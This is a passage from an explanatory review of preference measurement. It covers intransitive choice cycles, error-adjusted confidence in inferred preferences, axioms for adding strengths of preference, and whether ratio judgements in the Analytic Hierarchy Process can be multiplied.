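Birnbaum and Bahra tested 136 people for cycles in three sets of gambles. The sets used the same steps in prizes and probabilities, so anyone who ignored small differences in one set should have ignored them in the others. The researchers found each person's most common pattern of answers in each set. In 333 cases, this pattern was the same whichever gamble appeared first on the screen, and only 7 of those patterns were cyclic. Only one person had cyclic patterns in two sets that a single lexicographic semiorder could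 explain. But that person's other choices violated the rule's prediction that when two gambles have the same chance of winning, changing that chance for both shouldn't reverse the preference.

There is more evidence of cycles with gambles that Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed for the purpose. In one set of three, each gamble has three equally likely prizes:

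- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10, 10 or 10.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

Suppose the colour of a marble (red, white or blue) determines the prize in three gambles, X, Y and Z. X pays more than Y for two of the three colours, Y pays more than Z for two, and Z pays more than X for two. Anyone who chooses the gamble that is more likely to pay more will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Birnbaum had students judge four such sets in 30 short sessions, with every pair appearing twice in each. He excluded two students who seemed to be answering at random, which left 22. For 20 of them, the most common pattern of true preferences was transitive. But seven showed statistically significant cyclic patterns at least part of the time, and 14 changed their true preferences during the study, even though the 30 sessions together took less than two hours. About 14% of the estimated true patterns were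 cyclic. One student began with mostly transitive answers but gave the same cycle without exception in the last eight sessions. Over the whole study, this student's choice frequencies still satisfied the triangle inequality for all four sets.

Such cycles seem to be much more common in some groups than in others. For the same four sets, Birnbaum used his model to estimate the share at 44% in Butler and Pogrebna's data. That figure is probably too high, because he picked these sets for the high number of cycles they had produced in that experiment, more than any others. When 220 other students later judged the same gambles, the estimate was only about 3%.

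Other methods also give mixed results. Cillo and her co-authors tailored gambles to each participant to provoke cycles, but saw only a few. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way their model predicted. But as Jim's advisor shows, a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity even if their preferences are always transitive.

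More recently, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate preferences from noise. People tend to decide more slowly when two options are close in value, so response times provide information that choices alone do not. The researchers concluded that a substantial proportion of transitivity violations are genuine. An earlier version of the paper put the proportion at 19% in one dataset and 14% in another, counting only cycles for which the method could establish people's preferences. Most cycles were therefore not shown to be genuine, but enough were that researchers cannot dismiss all cycles as noise.

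### How far to trust an inferred direction

For most people, errors are a bigger threat to an inferred preference than intransitivity. In Birnbaum's 30-session study, people reversed 13.5% of their answers within a session, which corresponds to an error rate of about 7%. Suppose someone with transitive preferences makes independent errors at this rate, and all six rankings of A, B and C are equally likely before we ask anything. The table shows how confident we can be that they prefer A to C.

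| Answers | Chance that the person prefers A to C |
|---|---|
| A ≻ B and B ≻ C, once each | 88% |
| A ≻ C, once | 93% |
| A ≻ B and B ≻ C, twice each | 99% |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ≻ C, once each | 99% |

Inferring a preference from two answers is less reliable than asking about it once, because either answer could be wrong. Longer chains are only slightly less reliable. With three answers, A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ D, the chance that the person prefers A to D is 86%, because the person often still prefers A to D when one of the answers is wrong. Real error rates vary between pairs, so this figure is only a rough guide.

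If a particular inferred preference matters, asking about it directly is the most efficient check. In the table, one direct question adds as much confidence as repeating both A against B and B against C. It can also reveal a cycle, whereas repeating the other two questions would only make us more confident in an inference that is wrong for a person with cyclic preferences. Repeated questions are more useful for estimating the error rate across a whole survey.

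If the direct answer contradicts the inference, the researcher can ask all three questions again. With a 7% error rate, someone with transitive preferences who has given a cycle once will repeat it only about 6% of the time. It is best to ask again soon, after a few other questions, because over a longer gap a different answer is more likely to reflect a change of mind. In the 30-session study, reversals rose from 13.5% within a session to 18.1% between sessions.

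## When can strengths of preference be added?

Suppose someone says that A is 3 points better than B and that B is 4 points better than C. If their preferences are transitive, they prefer A to C. To infer that A is 7 points better than C, we also have to assume that strengths of preference add up along the chain. We can't justify that assumption from answers that give only the direction of each preference.

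A ranking reveals a little about strength of preference. If A ≻ B ≻ C, then A's lead over C must be larger than A's lead over B, whatever numbers we choose to represent the ranking, because B lies between A and C. Baccelli (2023) points this out in *Ordinal utility differences* as an exception to a conclusion economists often draw, that a ranking contains no information about differences because any numbers in the right order describe it equally well.

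With four items, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, there are six preferences and 15 ways to compare two of them. The ranking settles the nine comparisons in which one preference lies inside the other, as B over C lies inside A over D, and leaves six open. Three of the six are between single steps in the ranking: A over B, B over C, and C over D. The other three are A over B against B over D, C over D against A over C, and A over C against B over D.

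### Asking about two preferences at once

To settle the rest, a researcher has to ask which of two preferences is stronger. AB ≽ CD means that the preference for A over B is at least as strong as the preference for C over D, and AB ∼ CD means that they are equally strong. If the person prefers A to B, the strength of AB is positive and that of BA is negative.

In *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, Suppes and Winet (1955) proposed getting such judgements from trades. A housewife who owns no appliances receives a toaster and a waxer. She can exchange the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she gives up the toaster, the researcher concludes that she prefers the waffle iron to the toaster at least as strongly as she prefers the blender to the waxer. With enough offers, the researcher could compare every difference in preference with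 every other.

### The conditions for adding strengths

Five conditions on these judgements are enough to give each item a score whose differences represent strengths of preference:

- **Ordering:** for any two preferences, AB ≽ CD or CD ≽ AB, or both. If AB ≽ CD and CD ≽ EF, then AB ≽ EF.
- **Reversal:** if AB ≽ CD, then DC ≽ BA. If A's lead over B is larger than C's lead over D, then B is further behind A than D is behind C.
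- **Concatenation:** if AB ≽ A′B′ and BC ≽ B′C′, then AC ≽ A′C′.
- **Solvability:** if C is further above E than A is above B, and D is less far above E than that, then there is an item F with FE ∼ AB. In other words, there is always an item in the right place to copy a difference.
- **Archimedean condition:** a series of items that rises in equal steps and never passes some fixed item must come to an end. However small the step, a finite number of copies will therefore cover any gap.

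If all five hold, there is a function u that gives each item a score, such that AB ≽ CD exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D). Any other function v that does the same has the form v = αu + β, where α is positive. The scores therefore form an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero and unit. For example, if scores of 7, 4 and 0 for A, B and C represent someone's strengths of preference, so do 24, 18 and 10. In both versions, the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C equals the difference between A and C (3 + 4 = 7 and 6 + 8 = 14).

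Suppes and Winet's original theorem used eleven axioms and represented the size of each difference regardless of its direction. Their version of concatenation applies only if B lies between A and C, and B′ between A′ and C′. Without this restriction it would fail, because a step of 5 up followed by a step of 5 down ends where it started. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, note that signed differences, which include direction, suited Suppes's aims better, and that he provided axioms for them with David Krantz, Duncan Luce and Amos Tversky in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Köbberling (2006), in *Strength of preference and cardinal utility*, found simpler and more general conditions from which the earlier results follow.

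### What concatenation adds to transitivity

Concatenation extends transitivity from the direction of a preference to its strength. It reduces to ordinary transitivity when A′, B′ and C′ are all the same item. The preference for an item over itself has zero strength, so AB ≽ A′B′ then means only that A is at least as good as B.

When the three items are different, concatenation lets us make inferences that transitivity doesn't. Suppose a person's preference for A over B is as strong as their preference for D over E, and their preference for B over C is stronger than their preference for E over F. We can then infer that they prefer A to C more strongly than D to F, even if nobody has asked about either pair. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe this as the condition that shows where addition comes from. We add lengths by laying rods end to end. We can't do that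 with preferences, but the preferences for A over B and for B over C share B, and together they make up the preference for A over C. This also gives a meaning to adding differences in sensation, as critics of the loudness scale had demanded.

People can violate concatenation even if their strict preferences are transitive. For example, someone choosing between jobs might ignore salary differences of less than $1,000. Jobs X, Y and Z differ only in salary, paying $51,800, $50,900 and $50,000. Jobs A, B and C differ only in the commute, which takes 20, 25 and 30 minutes. This person slightly prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between X and Y or between Y and Z. By concatenation, their preference for A over C should be at least as strong as their preference for X over Z. But they notice the $1,800 difference between X and Z, and may care more about it than about ten minutes of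 commuting. No set of scores can represent these strengths as differences between scores.

Even if all five conditions hold, a person's ratings may not add up. Suppose the true differences are 9 for A over B and 16 for B over C, so 25 for A over C, but the person reports their square roots, 3, 4 and 5. A researcher who adds the first two ratings will infer 7 for A over C, but the person's direct answer is 5. The ratings still rank every difference correctly, so with enough items the researcher could recover the true differences from that ranking alone. The theorem justifies adding differences between the scores it constructs, which may not match the ratings people give.

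### What a short list leaves open

With only a few items, even a perfect ranking of strengths leaves the scores imprecise. Suppose there are three items. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so we can score the worst item 0 and the best 1, which leaves the middle item with a score x somewhere between them. If the person says that the step from worst to middle is larger than the step from middle to best, then x > 1 − x, so x is above 1/2. No further comparison of these items would narrow the range, so 0.51 and 0.99 fit the answers equally well.

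A fourth item helps only a little. The table starts from the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, with A set to 1 and D set to 0, and adds one answer at a time.

| Answer | Possible scores for B | Possible scores for C |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking alone | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1, below B |
| B over C is stronger than A over B | 1/2 to 1 | 0 to 1, below B |
| C over D is stronger than B over C | 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1, below B |
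| A over C is stronger than C over D | 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1/2 |

The three answers settle all six comparisons that the ranking left open. For example, the preference for A over B is weaker than that for B over C, which is weaker than that for C over D, so the preference for A over B is also weaker than that for C over D. But B's score could still be anywhere strictly between 2/3 and 1.

Ties are much more informative. If the person says that all three steps are equally strong, the scores must be 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Ties can also give exact scores when the steps are unequal. For example, if A over B is as strong as B over C, and C over D is as strong as A over C, the scores must be 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 0. In general, n items have n − 1 steps, and it takes n − 2 independent equations to fix their relative sizes.

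Solvability is a stricter requirement. On a finite list without ties, it holds only if all the steps between neighbouring items are equal. If one step were larger than the smallest, solvability would require an item exactly the smallest step above its lower end, but there are no items between neighbours. Suppes and Winet required a midpoint between every two items, which is impossible on a finite list if the person prefers any item to another. They acknowledged that their six appliances could not satisfy the axioms and that a longer list would only come closer.

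Suppes and Zinnes describe a practical solution: build a standard set of equally spaced items and compare everything else with it. Chemists do something similar when they weigh an object against standard weights. With eleven standard items, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, a researcher can place any other item in that range to within 0.1. Halving the steps doubles the precision. Finding items exactly the right distance apart is difficult, though it is easier with sums of money or volumes of sound than with jobs or research papers.

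The theorem shows that scores exist if the five conditions hold, but answers about a short list of unequally spaced items can't satisfy solvability. Without solvability, ordering, reversal and concatenation don't guarantee that any scores fit the answers. Suppes and Zinnes report a proof by Suppes and the logician Dana Scott that no simple finite list of axioms can identify all the finite cases in which scores exist.

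Researchers can instead search for the scores directly. Each answer gives a linear inequality. If someone prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, then u(A) − u(B) > u(C) − u(D). A computer can check whether any scores satisfy all the inequalities or, if none do, find scores that violate them as little as possible. *Estimation of Attribute Weights from Preference Comparisons* uses linear programming in this way to estimate how much each feature of a product matters to a buyer. It recommends asking people to compare pairs of pairs as well as single pairs, because it aims for an interval scale.

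### When a rating scale runs out

Many surveys ask people to rate the strength of each preference, say from 0 for no preference to 10 for the strongest possible. Suppose a person rates A over B at 6 and B over C at 7. For the ratings to add up, A over C would have to be 13, which is above the maximum. If the person also prefers C to D, they may have to rate both A over C and A over D at 10. If strengths are assumed to add, these two ratings imply that C and D are equally good.

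If strengths of preference are rated in whole numbers and no two items tie, each item in the ranking must be at least one point better than the next, so the best of n items must be at least n − 1 points better than the worst. On a scale that ends at 10, the ratings can add up for at most eleven items, and with eleven, each step must be exactly one point. The 15 research documents in Sempere's study would need a scale that goes up to at least 14.

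People who expect to run out of room at the top of the scale may give lower ratings to large differences. The ratings then no longer add up, but they may still put the differences in the right order, like the square roots in the earlier example. If a person reaches the top of the scale, some of the order is lost too.

Rating each item separately avoids the ceiling but doesn't show that strengths add. If someone rates A, B and C at 90, 60 and 20 out of 100, the differences of 30 and 40 add up to the 70 points between A and C. The differences between any three numbers add up this way, even random ones, so this isn't evidence about the person. To check whether a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale, the researcher could take two other items that are also 30 points apart, rated 50 and 20, and ask whether the person's preference between them is as strong as their preference for A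 over B.

### Is strength of preference observable?

An economist might accept this mathematics and still deny that anyone can observe which of two preferences is stronger. Baccelli and Mongin divide this position, called ordinalism, into three claims: utility numbers only represent preferences, preferences only rank options, and observers can learn only that ranking from choices.

Pareto had mentioned that a consumer might know which of two changes was more satisfying, but he considered such judgements too imprecise for science. In 1934 the economist Oskar Lange tried to build a utility scale from them. His proof was unsound, but the mathematician Franz Alt soon provided a valid one. Roy Allen, another economist, objected in 1935 that no act of choice could express the assumption behind Lange's scale, so only introspection or asking people about their experiences could support it.

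Suppes and Winet replied that they saw little reason to be ashamed of introspection in fields such as welfare economics, which studies how well off people are. They also argued that choices can reveal strengths of preference. Suppose Jones owns two goods and can pay to replace each with something he likes better. If he would pay at least as much for the first replacement as for the second, the first is at least as large an improvement. This assumes only that he would pay more for larger improvements. If he would pay $50 for the first and $25 for the second, we can infer that the first improvement is larger, but not that it is twice as large.

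The appliance trades can also be described as ordinary choices. A housewife who exchanges the toaster for the waffle iron ends up with the waffle iron and the waxer, when she could have had the toaster and the blender. If the value of two appliances is the sum of their separate values, her choice means that

u(waffle iron) + u(waxer) ≥ u(toaster) + u(blender).

Rearranging gives u(waffle iron) − u(toaster) ≥ u(blender) − u(waxer), which compares differences. But adding the utilities is a substantial assumption. It fails if owning one appliance makes another more or less useful, as owning a mixer may do for a blender. Suppes and Winet recognised this and suggested testing the assumption with the trades themselves.

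Baccelli and Mongin note that the payment method works only if Jones's preferences about money don't depend on which goods he owns. They also note that the trades work most naturally when both exchanges are improvements. If both would leave the housewife worse off, she would refuse them, so the experimenter has to force her to pick one, which makes her choice less reliable evidence. As late as 1965, Luce and Suppes knew of no experiment that had measured utility differences by either method. Researchers have also tried to infer strengths from choices between gambles and from how often people choose each item, but these approaches require other assumptions.

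These replies show that choices can sometimes carry information about strength, but not that a particular survey has measured it. Measuring strength through trades requires assumptions about how goods combine, while asking directly relies on people's ability to judge their own preferences. Since the two methods could go wrong for different reasons, agreement between them would be better evidence than consistent answers to either one.

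In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson raised a different objection. He called concatenation an "arbitrary restriction" and saw no reason why a person's preferences should satisfy it. Baccelli replies that the comparisons of strength that follow from a ranking alone already satisfy concatenation, reversal and the Archimedean condition. Concatenation is therefore compatible with ordinalism. But these comparisons are incomplete, since the ranking leaves some differences uncompared. Samuelson was right that concatenation needs testing, because a person can violate it when they fill in the missing comparisons, as the job seeker did.

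### Using only part of the ordering

A researcher can go beyond a bare ranking without needing a complete ordering of strengths. *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* (Jansen, Blocher and colleagues, 2021) uses preference systems, which have two parts. The first records which items a person considers at least as good as which others, and the second records which of these preferences are at least as strong as which others. Either part can be incomplete, so the person can leave a comparison open if they can't rank two items or can't tell which preference is stronger.

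A preference system is consistent if at least one set of scores agrees with everything in both parts. Usually many sets do, and the method keeps them all. The researcher can also set the smallest difference worth taking into account, which excludes any set of scores that puts a strictly preferred option ahead by less than that.

Asking directly for a complete system would take far too long. For 10 items, Jansen and colleagues count 45 questions about the items and 4,950 about strengths, which is the number of ways to choose two of the 100 ordered pairs. Most of those 4,950 are unnecessary if we assume that scores exist. Once we know a strict ranking of the 10 items, signs, reversal and nesting leave 540 comparisons open. Of those, 210 are duplicates, because comparing A over C with B over D is the same as comparing A over B with C over D. Concatenation will settle some of the remaining 330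 as the answers come in, but that still leaves too many for most surveys.

Jansen and colleagues propose two ways to learn about strengths while asking only about pairs of items. One is to time the answers and treat quicker decisions as stronger preferences. This adds no questions, but a person may also decide quickly because a pair is familiar, or slowly because a description is long. The other is to have the person label each preference, for example as weak, moderate or strong. The labels only need to be in the right order, so they don't have to add up, and it matters less that the scale has a highest label. But three labels can't distinguish all 45 preferences, so the order of strengths is only approximate.

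An approximate order may be enough for the decision. The three answers in the table place C's score between 1/3 and 1/2, so a researcher can conclude, without picking a score for C, that the improvement from C to A is more than half as large as the improvement from D to A. If the decision depends on whether B scores above 0.8, these answers aren't enough, and the researcher needs to compare B with another item between A and D.

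## When can "three times as good" be multiplied?

Suppose someone says that A is three times as good as B and that B is four times as good as C. To infer that A is 12 times as good as C, we have to assume **multiplicative consistency**, which means that the stated ratio of A to C equals the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C.

The rule follows if every item has a fixed positive value v and every answer is the ratio of two of these values, because B's value cancels out:

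v(A)/v(B) × v(B)/v(C) = v(A)/v(C).

Conversely, if a person's answers about every pair obey the rule, we can give C the value 1 and every other item its stated ratio to C. The ratios between these values then match every answer, and any other values that fit differ only in their unit.

Thomas Saaty, who developed the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), called answers consistent only if they obey this rule. Chiclana, Herrera-Viedma and colleagues (2009), in *Cardinal Consistency of Reciprocal Preference Relations*, explain that he wanted a chain of comparisons to preserve the intensity of preferences as well as their direction. They recommend a version of the rule for surveys that rate each preference from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for indifference. If A over B is 0.8 and B over C is 0.9, adding the distances from 0.5 would put A over C at 1.2, which is off the scale. Their version in effect multiplies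 odds. A rating of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 and 0.9 means 9 to 1, so A over C has odds of 36 to 1, or a rating of about 0.97. The result always stays on the scale, but that doesn't show that people use the scale this way.

### What the rule presupposes

Ratios need a meaningful zero. For preferences, the natural candidate is an option that leaves the person no better or worse off, such as receiving nothing.

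The items also need values of the same sign. If B is worth −2 and C is worth −4, C's value is twice B's, but C is worse. If A is worth 6, its ratio to B is −3, which nobody would give as an answer to "how many times as good?" Ratios can't be chained through an item worth zero, because no multiple of zero equals any other value.

Finally, respondents have to mean their numbers literally, so that if A is three times as good as B and B is four times as good as C, then A is 12 times as good as C. The response scale can make this impossible. The AHP often uses whole numbers from 1 to 9. If fractional answers aren't allowed and no two items tie, each item must be at least twice as good as the next. The best of five items would then be at least 2⁴ = 16 times as good as the worst, so no more than four items can fit on the scale consistently. Saaty recommends grouping items so that those being compared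 don't differ too much. This avoids very large ratios, but similar items may need a ratio such as 1.3, which a whole number can't express.

### What does "50 times as valuable" mean?

On Sempere's interpretation, a person who gives this answer is indifferent between one copy of the better item and 50 of the other. This gives us a reason to multiply. If A is as good as three B's and each B is as good as four C's, we can replace the B's one at a time and end with 12 C's. Each replacement assumes that a B is still worth four C's when the person also has other B's and C's.

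Even if the replacements work, the number of copies may not equal the ratio of the values. Suppose each extra copy adds less, so that n copies are worth only √n times as much as one. If A is three times as valuable as B, it is as good as nine B's. If B is four times as valuable as C, it is as good as 16 C's. A is then 12 times as valuable as C, but as good as 9 × 16 = 144 C's. These numbers of copies multiply correctly, but they are exchange rates rather than ratios of value. A funder choosing between one A and many C's needs the exchange rate of 144, while someone who wants to know how much more good A does than a single C needs the ratio of 12.

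The answer could instead be a bare judgement of magnitude, like those behind Stevens's loudness scale. Defenders of the AHP have appealed to Stevens's work, and critics have replied that such comparisons are ambiguous, especially for intangibles. If the person has no trade in mind, we can't check the number against one, so we have to look at how the answers combine.

### Doubling and tripling

In 1996 the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens worked out what Stevens had been assuming. The assumptions are easiest to test by asking people to produce a ratio, for example by adjusting a tone until it sounds twice as loud as another. Narens (2006), in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture*, describes two properties that such adjustments might have:

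- **Commutativity:** doubling and then tripling gives the same result as tripling and then doubling.
- **Multiplicativity:** doubling and then tripling gives the same result as a single instruction to make the tone six times as loud.

If commutativity and some technical conditions hold, a ratio scale can describe the person's adjustments. But we can take "three times" to mean a ratio of 3 on that scale only if multiplicativity also holds.

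Narens and Duncan Luce developed theories that allow one property without the other. In a separable representation, the number p that a person uses when comparing z with x satisfies

W(p) = ψ(z)/ψ(x).

Here ψ gives the subjective size of each stimulus, and W, the subjective weighting function, converts the person's number into the ratio it stands for. Suppose "twice" stands for a ratio of 2.5, "three times" for 4 and "six times" for 7. Applying "twice" and "three times" in succession, in either order, multiplies the subjective size by 2.5 × 4 = 10, but applying "six times" once multiplies it by 7.

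Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) tested both properties on ten listeners, including themselves. Each listener made every type of adjustment 15 times from each of two starting levels. The order of doubling and tripling made no significant difference in 17 of 19 tests. The researchers then tested multiplicativity in those 17 cases, and it failed in 16. For most listeners, doubling and tripling produced a tone about 5 decibels louder than the one they set for "six times as loud", and louder even than the one they set for "seven times".

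In *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness*, Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum (2021) asked 20 people to match sounds to lights, for example by making the sound three times as loud as the light was bright. Order mattered in 7 of 40 tests and multiplicativity failed in 17. This time, the sequence with "six times" tended to give the larger result. The size and direction of the distortion seem to depend on the task, so a correction worked out for one survey may not suit another.

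Ellermeier and Kattner (2026) report in *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions* that, as with loudness, studies of brightness, circle size, tone duration and pitch intervals have typically found commutativity for most people, while multiplicativity often failed. In their own experiment, commutativity held for most of the 13 participants.

### A test with distances

In *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri (2010) applied this theory to the AHP. They asked 69 economics students in Italy to compare the distances from Milan to Turin, Venice, Rome, Naples and Palermo. For each of the ten pairs of cities, a student said which city was farther away and how many times as far, using a whole number from 1 to 9. Students earned more money for more accurate answers.

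The standard AHP model treats each answer as a true ratio of the person's values multiplied by a random error. Bernasconi and colleagues added a systematic distortion. If z is the logarithm of the ratio between two subjective distances, their model predicts that the logarithm of the answer is

z + βz³ + random error.

If β is zero, the model reduces to the standard one. If β is negative, people understate ratios, and they understate large ratios the most.

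The researchers fitted the model to each student separately and rejected the undistorted version for 47 of the 69. Most students understated the ratios, and understated larger ratios more, while only four tended to overstate them. When someone understates large ratios in this way, multiplying their answers along a chain predicts a higher direct answer than the one they give. Sempere's respondents also gave direct answers that were lower than the products of their chains.

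Bernasconi and colleagues then asked whether random error or distortion caused more of the inconsistency. The AHP measures inconsistency with the largest eigenvalue of the table of answers, which equals the number of items if the answers multiply perfectly and is higher if they don't. Removing the estimated random errors brought the eigenvalue only slightly closer to 5, the number of items. Removing the distortion as well brought it to exactly 5, but this was guaranteed because the model assumes that nothing else causes inconsistency. The informative result is therefore the small effect of removing the errors.

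Any individual student's curve calls for caution because the method estimates four relative distances and β from just ten answers. Requiring whole numbers also causes some inconsistency by itself. Starting from Turin, the cities' distances from Milan increase by factors of about 2.0, 2.0, 1.3 and 1.3. A student who knew every distance and rounded correctly would answer 2, 2, 1 and 1, which multiply to 4, but would answer 7 for Palermo against Turin. Bernasconi and colleagues reply that they found similar results in another distance experiment that allowed any number as an answer.

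The experiment also used distances, which have an obvious zero and may have been familiar to students from maps. It is probably harder to judge how many times as valuable one item is as another, but these results don't show how people would distort those answers.

### Which distortions does a consistency check catch?

Suppose a person makes no random errors but reports a true ratio r as f(r). Their answers multiply for every possible chain only if

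f(r × s) = f(r) × f(s)

for all ratios r and s. Any power satisfies this, because (rs)ᵏ = rᵏ × sᵏ. If larger ratios always get larger answers, only powers satisfy it. A check on multiplication can therefore catch every systematic distortion of this kind except a power, provided that the survey includes enough different ratios.

The table shows how this works when A is truly three times as good as B and B is four times as good as C, so A is 12 times as good as C. The last row uses Bernasconi and colleagues' formula with β = −0.05, a value chosen for illustration.

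| How the person reports ratios | A to B | B to C | A to C, multiplied | A to C, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Squared | 9 | 16 | 144 | 144 |
| As square roots | 1.7 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Times 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 27 | 18 |
| Large ratios compressed | 2.8 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 5.6 |

Someone who multiplies every ratio by a constant c fails the check. The product of a two-link chain contains c twice, while the direct answer contains it once. Each extra link adds another factor of c. In the table, the product is 1.5 times the direct answer, and with four links it would be 1.5³, or about 3.4, times the direct answer.

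This distortion also shows up if we ask about a pair in both directions. The person would say that A is 4.5 times as good as B and that B is 0.5 times as good as A, but the two numbers should multiply to 1. The AHP wouldn't reveal this, because it assumes that the second answer is the reciprocal of the first. According to Bernasconi and colleagues, experiments on loudness have found that people's numbers are off even for equal stimuli, as a constant factor would imply. Their own earlier experiment on distances did not find this.

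Ratios that have been squared or square-rooted pass every check and keep the items in the right order, but they can lead to bad decisions. The true values of A, B and C are 12, 4 and 1, so four B's are worth more than one A if the values of copies add up. If someone squares their ratios, we get values of 144, 16 and 1 and would conclude that one A is worth more than twice as much as four B's. If we divided a budget in proportion to value, squaring would raise A's share from 71% to 89%.

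The distance experiment has the same limitation. Its formula can't distinguish a power distortion from a real difference in subjective distance, because raising every ratio to the same power produces answers that perfectly fit a different set of values. The 22 students who passed the test might still have exaggerated or understated every ratio in this way.

So making answers more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. If the AHP's inconsistency measure is too high, people using the method are asked to reconsider until their answers nearly multiply. The person in the last row of the table could do this by raising the direct answer to 9.8, which is closer to the truth, or by lowering the other two answers to about 2.2 and 2.5, which are both further from the truth. *A re-examination of the algebraic properties of the AHP* (Bernasconi, 2011) likewise finds that the measure is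 of limited use for judging the quality of a ratio scale.

Power distortions occur in practice. In *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige*, Hardin and Birnbaum (1990) asked 50 students how many times as prestigious one occupation was as another. Some students saw example ratios up to 4 and others saw examples up to 64, but all were told they could use other numbers. The median student in the first group judged a physician to be 4 times as prestigious as a trash collector. In the second group, the median was 64.

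Across all the pairs, the second group's median answers were roughly the cube of the first group's. Both sets of answers nearly fit a ratio model, with departures from it making up only about 2% of the systematic variation in their logarithms. We therefore can't use multiplicative consistency to choose among 4, 64 and other powers of 4.

To find the right power, we need at least one ratio that we know independently. For example, we could ask the person to compare one copy of an item with two copies, if we are willing to assume that two are worth twice as much. If the person says two copies are 4 times as good, they seem to be squaring their ratios, and we can take the square root of their other answers. This works only if they distort every ratio in the same way.

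### Do people judge ratios at all?

The students' answers about prestige look more like positions on a scale whose ends the examples had set than like calculated ratios. The psychologist Warren Torgerson had suggested in 1961 that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli, and report it as a ratio or a difference depending on the instructions. In one of the experiments he relied on, which Narens describes, 18 listeners were asked to set a tone between two others, once so that the two steps were equal differences in loudness and once so that they were equal ratios. Between loudness values of 1 and 9, the equal-difference midpoint would be 5 and the equal-ratio midpoint would be 3, but 13 of the listeners set the same tone both times.

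A stronger test compares how people order many pairs by ratio and by difference. The ratio of 4 to 1 is larger than the ratio of 7 to 3, but the difference is smaller, so if people can judge both, the two orders should differ for some pairs. *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1980) reanalysed nine experiments on qualities including heaviness, loudness, pitch, darkness and the likeableness of adjectives. The two orders were nearly the same in each experiment.

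Stanley Rule and Dwight Curtis objected that people might use both operations but distort their answers by raising them to a power, which would make it harder to tell whether they used one operation or two. Their estimates of the power averaged 1.47. Birnbaum found that with this value, a one-operation model fitted all nine experiments better than a two-operation model. When he fitted the power to the data instead, it exceeded 3 in all but one case. At powers that high, the two models make almost the same predictions.

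Birnbaum argues that if people use only one operation, it is subtraction. His explanation also shows why answers based on subtraction can pass a test of multiplication. The instructions often give examples such as 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Suppose a person treats these as seven evenly spaced labels and moves up one label for each unit of difference. A difference of one unit then gets the answer 2, a difference of two units gets 4, and a difference of d units gets 2ᵈ. Since 2ᵃ × 2ᵇ = 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, the answer for the sum of two differences is the product of their separate answers.

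Birnbaum and Barbara Mellers demonstrated this by asking people for the ratio of two American cities' "easterliness". Easterliness has no natural zero, so the question has no right answer, but a ratio model fitted the answers well. The ratio model produced two differently distorted maps of the country, one from easterliness and one from "westerliness", whereas a model based on subtraction produced a single map that resembled the real one.

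Subtraction could also explain why doubling and tripling give the same result in either order. If "twice" means adding one fixed amount and "three times" means adding another, the total is the same either way. Narens treats the two descriptions as mathematically interchangeable, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. Torgerson concluded that choosing between them would be "a decision, not a discovery".

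In *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*, Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) had 23 students judge how likeable people would be if described by adjectives such as "sincere" or "clumsy". The students judged simple ratios and differences, and also compared pairs of pairs, for example by judging how many times as large one difference in likeableness was as another. One set of scores could explain all six kinds of judgement if the students compared two people by subtraction, but not under simple alternatives based on ratios.

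The students' judgements of ratios *between differences* did behave like ratios. The difference in likeableness between two people has a natural zero, when they are equally likeable, even if likeableness itself has none. Veit's *Can people compare stimulus information by a ratio operation?* reaches the same conclusion, that people can judge ratios only when they are comparing differences or distances. Length seems to fit this account, since Birnbaum notes a study in which people used both operations to compare lengths.

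These experiments did not ask people to trade goods, so they don't rule out meaningful ratios when a respondent is thinking about exchanges or has a clear idea of what zero means. But if someone judges value by subtraction, an answer of "100 times as valuable" expresses a preference twice as strong as "10 times as valuable", because log 100 is twice log 10. We could still multiply the answers to predict what the person would say about another pair, but the product wouldn't be a ratio of values.

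A researcher who is unsure can ask about ratios of differences instead: "How many times as large is A's lead over B as B's lead over C?" This requires only an interval scale. If the answer is three, we can infer that A's lead over C is four times B's lead over C, but we can't infer how many times as good A is as C.

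## Does an item keep its value in combination with others?

Once researchers have values for A, B and C, they often want to use them to infer the value of things they never asked about, such as A and B together, a programme that helps 500 people, or a 40% chance of A. These inferences all assume that an item keeps its value in new combinations. Researchers call such assumptions "independence", but the word has at least three meanings, and evidence for independence in one sense isn't evidence for it in the others.

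| What we combine | Assumption | An inference it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Goods, or attributes of one item | **Preferential independence:** a preference between two options doesn't depend on what they have in common | Someone who prefers a raincoat to a book also prefers a raincoat and a lamp to a book and a lamp |
| Benefits to different people | **Marginality:** only each person's own chances of each benefit matter | If the decision-maker maximises expected utility, helping two people is worth the sum of helping each alone |
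| Possible outcomes of a gamble | **The independence axiom:** mixing two options with the same third outcome, in the same proportions, doesn't change the preference between them | Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, if they get C otherwise |

### Bundles of goods

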